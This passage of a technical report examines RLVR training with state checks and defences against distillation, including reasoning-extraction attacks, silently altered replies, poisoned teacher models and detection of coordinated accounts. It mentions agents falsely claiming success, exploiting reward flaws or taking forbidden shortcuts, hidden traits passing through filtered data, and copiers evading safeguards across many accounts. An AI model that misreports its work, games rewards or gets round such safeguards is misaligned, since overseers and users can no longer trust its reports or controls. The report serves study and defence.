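Salas repeated the training with eight new random seeds and tested each model three times. The scores ranged from 45 to 70, while the untrained model always scored 1. The trained model answered in about 1/56 of the time reasoning took.

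In another arm, an outside teacher, Phi-4-reasoning, wrote the plans used to train the ordinary Phi-4. The student rose from 2 correct plans out of 80 to 51, while its teacher got 30. The student led because it followed the format more reliably. It formatted all 80 plans correctly, while the teacher formatted only 41. Among correctly formatted plans, the teacher was right 73% of the time and the student 64%. The result rests on a single training run.

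These results don't show that the checker's filtering caused the improvement. To test whether it did, Salas chose one plan for each of the 24 solved problems in three ways: using VAL, asking the model to pick its best plan, or taking any plan in the right format. Salas then trained a separate student on each set of 24 plans and tested the students on 160 new problems.

| Who chose the plans | Valid plans out of 24 | Student's score, first seed | Average over eight later seeds |
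|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 | 64% | 39.0% |
| The model itself | 20 | 43% | 35.8% |
| Format only | 15 | 34% | 27.3% |

The first seed suggested a large advantage for the checker, but the later ones didn't confirm it. The checker's plans did clearly better than the model's own choices with two seeds and clearly worse with one. The other five seeds showed no clear difference, and the overall comparison was far from significant (p = 0.37). The comparison with format-only choices was closer to significance (p = 0.07) but also missed the usual threshold.

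The test could easily have missed a real effect, because 13 of the 24 problems had only one plan to choose from. Still, its result and the mixed results of filtering in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit of removing wrong examples is less certain than it seems. Filtering probably matters more when the teacher repeats a mistake or when a mistake, such as a duplicate payment, does lasting damage.

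Replay also passes examples that reach the right state in the wrong way. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the successful τ-bench runs it examined. Rules about the process can remove these examples, but the rules may be wrong too. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), such rules marked 71 successful training runs as violations, but 26 of those runs contained only legitimate actions that the rules had wrongly refused. The paper recommends checking the starting model's own attempts against the rules before training to find actions that the task requires but the rules refuse.

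Keeping only successful examples also means that nearly every example ends by reporting success, so the student rarely sees an agent admit that it failed. Filtering may therefore strengthen the habit of falsely claiming success, unless the developer adds some failed runs with truthful reports.

### Solutions the model already knew

A state check can't distinguish a solution the policy worked out from one it remembers. This is a concern for coding tasks, since OpenAI found that frontier models could recall some of the published fixes in SWE-bench Verified. The remedy is to generate new starting states, and programs like those of Zeng and colleagues can generate an unlimited number of them.

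A new instance is useful only if the remembered answer would fail on it. Changing the customer's name and the order number in a refund task isn't enough, because the same sequence of tool calls still works. Salas excluded new block problems that matched any of 2,207 published ones, even if the blocks had different names. For agents, it helps to vary the state so that the same request calls for different actions. In the tutoring environment, for instance, logging a student's attempt is right after a new submission but wrong if the attempt is already on file.

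Tasks like these also reveal when a policy has learned a simple rule instead of judgment. After training, the tutoring agent passed all 30 runs in which it had to explain something without changing the profile, up from 13. When it had to give feedback on a student's work, read the history and then decide what to record, it passed 12 of 30 runs both before and after training.

To measure memorisation, the developer compares scores on published and new tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose a policy passes 80% of 200 published tasks and 70% of 200 new ones. The gap is 2.3 standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance. With 50 tasks in each set, the same gap is only 1.2 standard errors and is weak evidence of memorisation. The difficulty has to match because harder new tasks would produce the same gap without memorisation. To help check the difficulty, the developer can solve the new tasks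 with a reliable program, or give both sets to a model trained before the published tasks appeared.

Fresh states don't help if the environment contains the answer, as in some training tasks in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026). A policy may also learn the patterns of a particular generator. Salas tested models on workflows from a generator they hadn't trained on, and the models improved overall, but only on some kinds of task. High scores on new instances therefore rule out recall of specific solutions but don't show that the skill extends beyond the training generator.

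### Traits that pass every check

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that have nothing to do with the task. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest, without the instruction. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the teacher's favourite far more often than before the fine-tuning.

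A checker for number lists would pass all of this training data. Similarly, a transcript of a correct refund can pass a state check and still carry a trait of the teacher's that is unrelated to refunds.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA's rank setting limits how complex the change to the model can be. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights instead. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, differed from the one used in training. With no system prompt, the rank-32 student named the wolf in 12.9% of its answers.

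Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. They tested small open models and found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues saw it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service's method isn't public, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

A developer can reduce the risk by updating all the weights, though this takes more computing resources than LoRA. The developer should also compare the student with its starting model on questions unrelated to the task. At least some of these tests should use the system prompt from training, because a test with a different one could miss the trait. The tests will still miss any traits that no one thinks to ask about.

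Training a model only on its own rollouts avoids importing traits from an outside teacher. But the teacher in these experiments was a copy of the student's starting model, given an extra instruction. A developer recreates these conditions by generating rollouts under a special prompt and then fine-tuning the model on them without that prompt. In ordinary RLVR, the policy generates rollouts and trains on them under the same prompt. Nief and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about RLVR.

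RLVR also preserves much of the starting model's behavior. In the ideal case, where training reaches the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting model, two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities. If the starting model flatters the user in 5% of its successful rollouts, the trained model will also do so in 5% of its own.

A trait can even spread if it happens to be more common in successful rollouts. Suppose the starting model passes half the time and flatters the user in 5% of its passes and 1% of its failures, or 3% overall. Once nearly all its rollouts pass, it flatters the user in close to 5% of them. The starting model may have acquired such traits from earlier fine-tuning or from model-written text in its pretraining data, and avoiding a teacher model in the last stage of training doesn't remove them.

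### Repeated rounds of checked data

When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, mistakes can accumulate and rarer kinds of output can disappear. Researchers call this decline model collapse. A checker should prevent part of it by keeping the mistakes it can detect out of the next round of training.

Salas's workflow experiments from 2026 provide a small test. The tasks asked a model to repair a faulty schedule while respecting the order of steps, the permitted tools and the time limits. In each round, Qwen generated schedules and trained on the ones that a checker accepted, and the resulting model generated the schedules for the next round. The tasks came from three generators, and the table gives the share of new tasks that the model solved on its first attempt:

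| Generator | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 44% | 69% | 73% |
| B | 15% | 55% | 78% | not tested |
| C | 45% | 100% | 98% | not tested |

The scores didn't fall noticeably in any of the three cases. The gains shrank, and the third round with generator A added too little to meet the standard Salas had set in advance. With generator C, the model solved everything after one round, so the test could no longer detect improvement. Two or three rounds are also too few to rule out a slow decline.

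A checker does little to preserve variety, and these pass rates don't measure it. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a kind of task and uses the rarer one in 5% of its accepted solutions. A training set of 24 accepted solutions has a 29% chance of omitting that method. The next model may then use it even less often, and the checker can't restore it because checking only selects from the model's output. A developer can catch this loss by counting the distinct correct solutions in each round and measuring pass@k along with accuracy.

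## Limiting what others can copy

A developer who trains with RLVR can keep the environments, starting states, hidden tests, checker code, scores and failed rollouts on its own machines and show customers only the finished model's outputs. How much this slows someone copying the model depends on how hard the withheld material would be to replace.

### What a developer can keep private

The environment is the most useful thing for a rival to obtain, since the rival can train a student model in it. Transcripts from a deployed agent can't replace it, because they show customers' shops and calendars rather than the invented ones used in training.

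Environments can leak through the companies that build them. A vendor that builds a copy of a website for one developer can sell it to another developer unless the contract forbids it. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a hand-built copy at $20,000, so a rival could also replace 500 of them for $10 million. Keeping those 500 secret is therefore worth about $10 million plus the time the rival loses, which isn't much for a company that trains frontier models.

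An outsider who lacks the starting states often can't tell whether an action was right, but tool results in published rollouts gradually reveal those states. If a simulated shop used for training has 2,000 orders and each published rollout shows five random ones, 1,000 rollouts reveal about 92% of the orders. A developer who generates starting states by program can easily replace leaked ones. A leak of the generator is worse, because a rival could then produce unlimited starting states.

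An outsider can see from hidden tests and checker code which conditions counted. These leak most easily through public benchmarks, since anyone can train on a task that comes with its tests. A scoring service that keeps the tests private is safer, but each verdict still reveals something about them. Pass/fail verdicts on ten well-chosen submissions can be enough to show which of ten possible conditions a checker tests. Reporting only one total for a large set of tasks reveals much less. Leaked checker code can also harm its owner, because a later policy may be trained on text that includes the code and learn what the checker doesn't test.

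A rival without the scores and failed rollouts lacks labelled mistakes and doesn't know which tasks were usefully difficult. These records leak if the developer publishes training logs or sends rollouts to an outside company for review. They are probably the least valuable part, because pass rates and typical mistakes vary between models, and anyone with the environment and the checker can produce new records.

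Staff who leave can take knowledge with them even if they take no files. They remember which tasks the policy learned from, how it exploited flaws in the rewards, and which fixes worked. Access limits can stop them from copying environments in bulk, but they can still use what they remember to build better ones at their next company.

No developer seems to have said publicly that it chose state-checked rewards to resist copying. In February 2026, Anthropic listed its defences as detection, intelligence sharing, access controls, and countermeasures in its products and models, but did not include the choice of reward. Researchers who built state checks gave other reasons, such as wanting to accept every sequence of actions that leads to the right result. The protection is a by-product, and copiers can partly get round it by having Claude generate their training tasks, as Anthropic says some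 do.

### Hidden reasoning

Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Like OpenAI, Anthropic shows users summaries of the reasoning and tries to stop anyone from recovering the full text.

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the system's responses. Their attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. OKDIARIO reports that the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that the attacks came from six different models.

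If each attempt were independent, recovering earlier reasoning would now take about 500 attempts on average instead of two, and recovering current reasoning about 110 instead of four. A campaign with thousands of accounts can still make many attempts, so the low rates help most if OpenAI also blocks the accounts quickly. The model changed along with the safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

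OpenAI trains the model to decline such requests while still explaining its answers. Classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs, including text it passes to other tools. The new models also tie stored reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that new safeguards have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer extracted reasoning tokens. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax was 150 to 400 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, about as much as the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, while a 99% cut would leave only 1.5 to 4 billion. The comparison is rough because Lambert counted all tokens and Anthropic counts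 only reasoning tokens.

Nobody has independently audited Anthropic's figures, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. They cover only Anthropic's own platform, so they don't show whether copiers have given up or gone to another provider. Presumably they also exclude any extraction that Anthropic didn't notice. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques.

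Even perfectly hidden reasoning would leave copiers the agent's tool calls and the summaries, which Javaheri and colleagues could expand into useful training text.

### Requests to grade answers

A copier can ask a model to grade a student model's answers and use the grades as rewards, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. OpenAI also says that a model can learn from another model's judgments about which answers are better and why.

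Refusing all grading requests would block many honest users, including teachers who ask models to mark essays, companies that use them to compare versions of a product, and researchers who use them as judges in experiments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have announced that it would refuse them all. Anthropic's February list includes tools for detecting attempts to draw out reasoning and for detecting coordinated accounts, but no separate tool for grading requests.

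A provider can withhold the token probabilities behind a verdict, which makes them harder to estimate but does less to hinder reinforcement learning on the verdicts. If the model would answer "Yes" with a probability of 0.8, a copier who can see the probabilities learns this from one request, while one who sees only text needs 64 requests to estimate it with a standard error of 0.05. But reinforcement learning doesn't need a precise estimate for each answer. A single "Yes" or "No" is a noisy but unbiased substitute for the probability, and much of the noise averages out over many rollouts.

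Detection has to rely on patterns, such as requests to grade thousands of different answers to the same questions against one rubric. Someone evaluating a product may produce a similar pattern on a smaller scale, and a copier can hide a large one by spreading requests across many accounts. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With that many accounts, a rival could collect 100,000 verdicts to train its own judge model by requesting only about five from each.

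These requests are less of a threat for state-checked tasks, where a grader that reads only the transcript will sometimes pass failures.

### Altered replies

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the copied data less useful. They also call for better detection and for providers to share intelligence.

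Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guardrails that changed its responses to suspected distillation requests without telling the user. Researchers objected that this could distort evaluations and research on advanced models, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026). Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly route such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

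The argument for secrecy is that copiers can use a visible switch to learn which requests exposed them. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. But secrecy may not last long against a serious copier. The agencies report that Chinese companies run quality checks to spot such countermeasures. If normal answers pass a copier's checker 90% of the time and altered ones 80%, the copier needs about 225 answers of each kind for the gap to reach three standard errors. An honest user who asks one question can't make this comparison and may act on a worse answer.

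A checker also lets the copier discard answers that the alteration has made wrong. To work despite this filter, the alteration has to leave the final answer correct while making the steps less instructive. Honest users also need those steps, to learn from them or to check the answer.

Blocking a whole subject is cruder but easier to justify when the subject is dangerous. Javaheri and colleagues mention a report that Claude Fable 5's block on cybersecurity requests stopped a rival from copying its cybersecurity skills.

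### Models trained to be bad teachers

A developer can also change the teacher model itself. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, gave a teacher extra reinforcement learning so that it still solved tasks but harmed students that learned from it. The training maximises

J = E[ task reward − β × D(teacher ‖ original teacher) + η × D(teacher ‖ stand-in) ]

D is the KL divergence, and the stand-in is a small model used in place of the copier's unknown student. The β term keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour. With η = 1, each response receives a bonus equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the stand-in's, so the bonus is largest for responses that are likely under the teacher but unlikely under the stand-in. Suppose the teacher gives two correct solutions log-probabilities of −60 and −65, and the stand-in gives them −150 and −80. The bonuses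 are 90 and 15, so training favours the first solution, which is more likely under the teacher and much less likely under the stand-in.

With η = −1, the same formula produces a teacher that is easier to learn from. A developer could in principle keep that version for training its own small models and sell access to the protected one.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on a Gemma teacher with 12 billion parameters and a Qwen teacher with 8 billion. The students were smaller models from the same families. The table gives accuracy on moderately hard mathematics problems:

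| Model | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before the extra training | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Protected teacher | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Student of the original teacher, on-policy distillation | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Student of the protected teacher | 16.5% | 21.5% |

The damaged students stated falsehoods confidently, got stuck repeating phrases, or reached the right answer and then abandoned it. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teachers the same half-finished text, the teachers kept the right answer in 89% to 95% of cases. The protected teachers were also worse than the originals at judging the students' own attempts. The original Gemma teacher ranked a student's wrong solution above a correct one on 22.8% of the problems, compared with 38.5% for the protected one.

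A copier who notices the collapse can go back to the undamaged student. For Gemma, the copier then loses only the 8.2 points that normal distillation would have added, not the 33 points between the two distilled students. For Qwen, there was no gain to lose, because distilling from the original teacher had already lowered the student's score on these problems. A copier might also train the damaged model further with RLVR. The damaged Gemma student still solved 33.9% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, down from 67.4% before distillation, so RLVR would have some correct attempts to reinforce.

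The students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, which customers who receive only text don't have. Each stand-in came from the same model family as the student, while a real copier may use a very different model. Zhan and colleagues' main results come from students tested directly after distillation, so those results don't show whether the damage would persist after RLVR.

The protection can also weaken the teacher. When Zhan and colleagues ran the extra training on mathematics alone, the Qwen teacher's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.5% to 48.2%. The Gemma teacher's score did not fall. A developer would need to test such a model on far more than the protected task before releasing it.

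### Finding a campaign across accounts

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The three agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. The people running these campaigns spread their requests over several services, so the agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see.

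Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic links accounts by their wording, timing and payment methods, and says it has banned some within two hours of a campaign's start.

Fast detection matters because useful data accumulates quickly. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day. At that rate, a two-hour campaign collects about 137,000 exchanges. It would take about twelve hours to collect 800,000, the number of examples in DeepSeek's distillation experiment. Detection after a week would mostly help identify who was responsible. Even a fast ban doesn't stop the copying, because the networks replace banned accounts.

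Javaheri and colleagues think detection across many related requests is more promising than changing individual responses, because a single request rarely reveals its purpose. Such detection could also catch people using a model as a grader. But they note that existing systems of this kind seem to have worked mainly after the fact. That has begun to change if Anthropic's two-hour bans are typical, but we can't tell from "sometimes within two hours" how long the average campaign runs.

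### Judging a defence after RLVR

A copier who has a checker of its own can use RLVR to repair much of what a defence has spoiled. The altered text from *Antidistillation Sampling* is an example, since its effect on one small student disappeared after RLVR at all but the strongest setting. A developer should therefore compare students after this further training:

share of the head start removed = (C − D) / (C − B)

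B is the score of a student trained with RLVR alone. C is the score when the student copies unprotected text before RLVR, and D is the score when it copies protected text before RLVR.

Suppose a student scores 50% after fine-tuning on copied normal text and 20% after fine-tuning on copied protected text. At this stage, the defence seems to lower the score by 30 points. After RLVR, the two students score 72% and 70%, and a student that never copied anything scores 60%. Copying normal text therefore adds 12 points, and the defence removes 2 of them, or 17%. It can't remove more than 12, because a copier who finds that the protected text lowers the student's score can leave it out.

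The developer should also count the rollouts each student needs to reach a given score. If a student trained on the protected text reaches the same score but needs twice as many rollouts, the defence has still increased the compute needed to copy. The test should also let the copier rephrase and filter the text. Javaheri and colleagues point out that defences based on subtle patterns in text often fail after rephrasing. They also note that published evaluations of such defences, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, stop right after distillation.

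Private environments matter because a copier can use RLVR to repair a student only on tasks that the copier can check. Answer keys for school mathematics are easy to find, so a defence on the outputs is unlikely to hold for long there. If success on an agent task depends on records or rules that the copier can't reproduce, the copier may have no good way to find and correct the damage to its student. Output defences should last longer on such tasks, and may do better than the experiments in mathematics suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

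### Costs to everyone else

Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards against extraction. If the safeguards screened every request at exactly that rate, an agent run of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one wrongful block. The share of blocks that affect honest users also depends on how rare copiers are. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a copier, and the system catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from copiers and 999 from honest users.

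Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer gets no answer, Clubic reports. This makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but some honest customers will pay for requests that were blocked by mistake. Some developers also had to change their software because, on several recent Claude models, new accounts can no longer edit the parts of a conversation that surround stored reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers other ways to support them. Anthropic has lost revenue too, as it says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

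Visible safeguards at least let users see when they have been mistaken for copiers. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum discussion, one user describes being switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning preprint. The answers were good enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without being told. If someone had been measuring Fable's capabilities, an unannounced switch would have invalidated the result.

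Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that it doesn't want to discourage authorised distillation. Outside researchers often have less certainty. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the open Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and calls the use of closed models for this a grey area. Strict enforcement could hurt small open projects more than large companies, which can pay for expert-written data or for intermediaries.

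Hiding the reasoning also takes evidence away from people who investigate how models behave. A full trace may show that an agent noticed a forbidden shortcut and decided to use it, while a summary may leave this out. Developers could give vetted auditors the full traces under contract, and give every customer a complete log of the agent's actions and the end state. The log and end state are enough to check whether the agent did the work, but they don't show why it acted as it did. Full traces can also leak memorised passwords and access keys, and Javaheri and colleagues cite earlier work which found that summaries help prevent this.

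### What to keep and what to release

Some things stay the same for every kind of reward. Customers need a record of what an agent did in their own systems, and auditors need more than customers do. The choices that depend on the reward are these:

| Reward | Keep private | Release | Protection to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's verdict | Rubrics and token probabilities | Verdicts in ordinary amounts, with a watch for coordinated use | Little, because rivals can buy verdicts elsewhere |
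| Answer key | Keys to unpublished questions | Answers with useful explanations, and a few sample questions | Little where rivals can find or make similar questions |
| Unit tests | Tests and scores for training tasks | A separate public benchmark, scored only as a total | Some, until the tests leak or rivals write their own |
| State check in common software | Generators, starting states and checker code | A small benchmark that shares no states with training | A delay, roughly as long as building a replacement takes |
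| State check on private records or unusual rules | The whole environment, including its records and rules | Audited results, without the underlying records | Strong for the reward, but only partial for behaviour that transcripts show |
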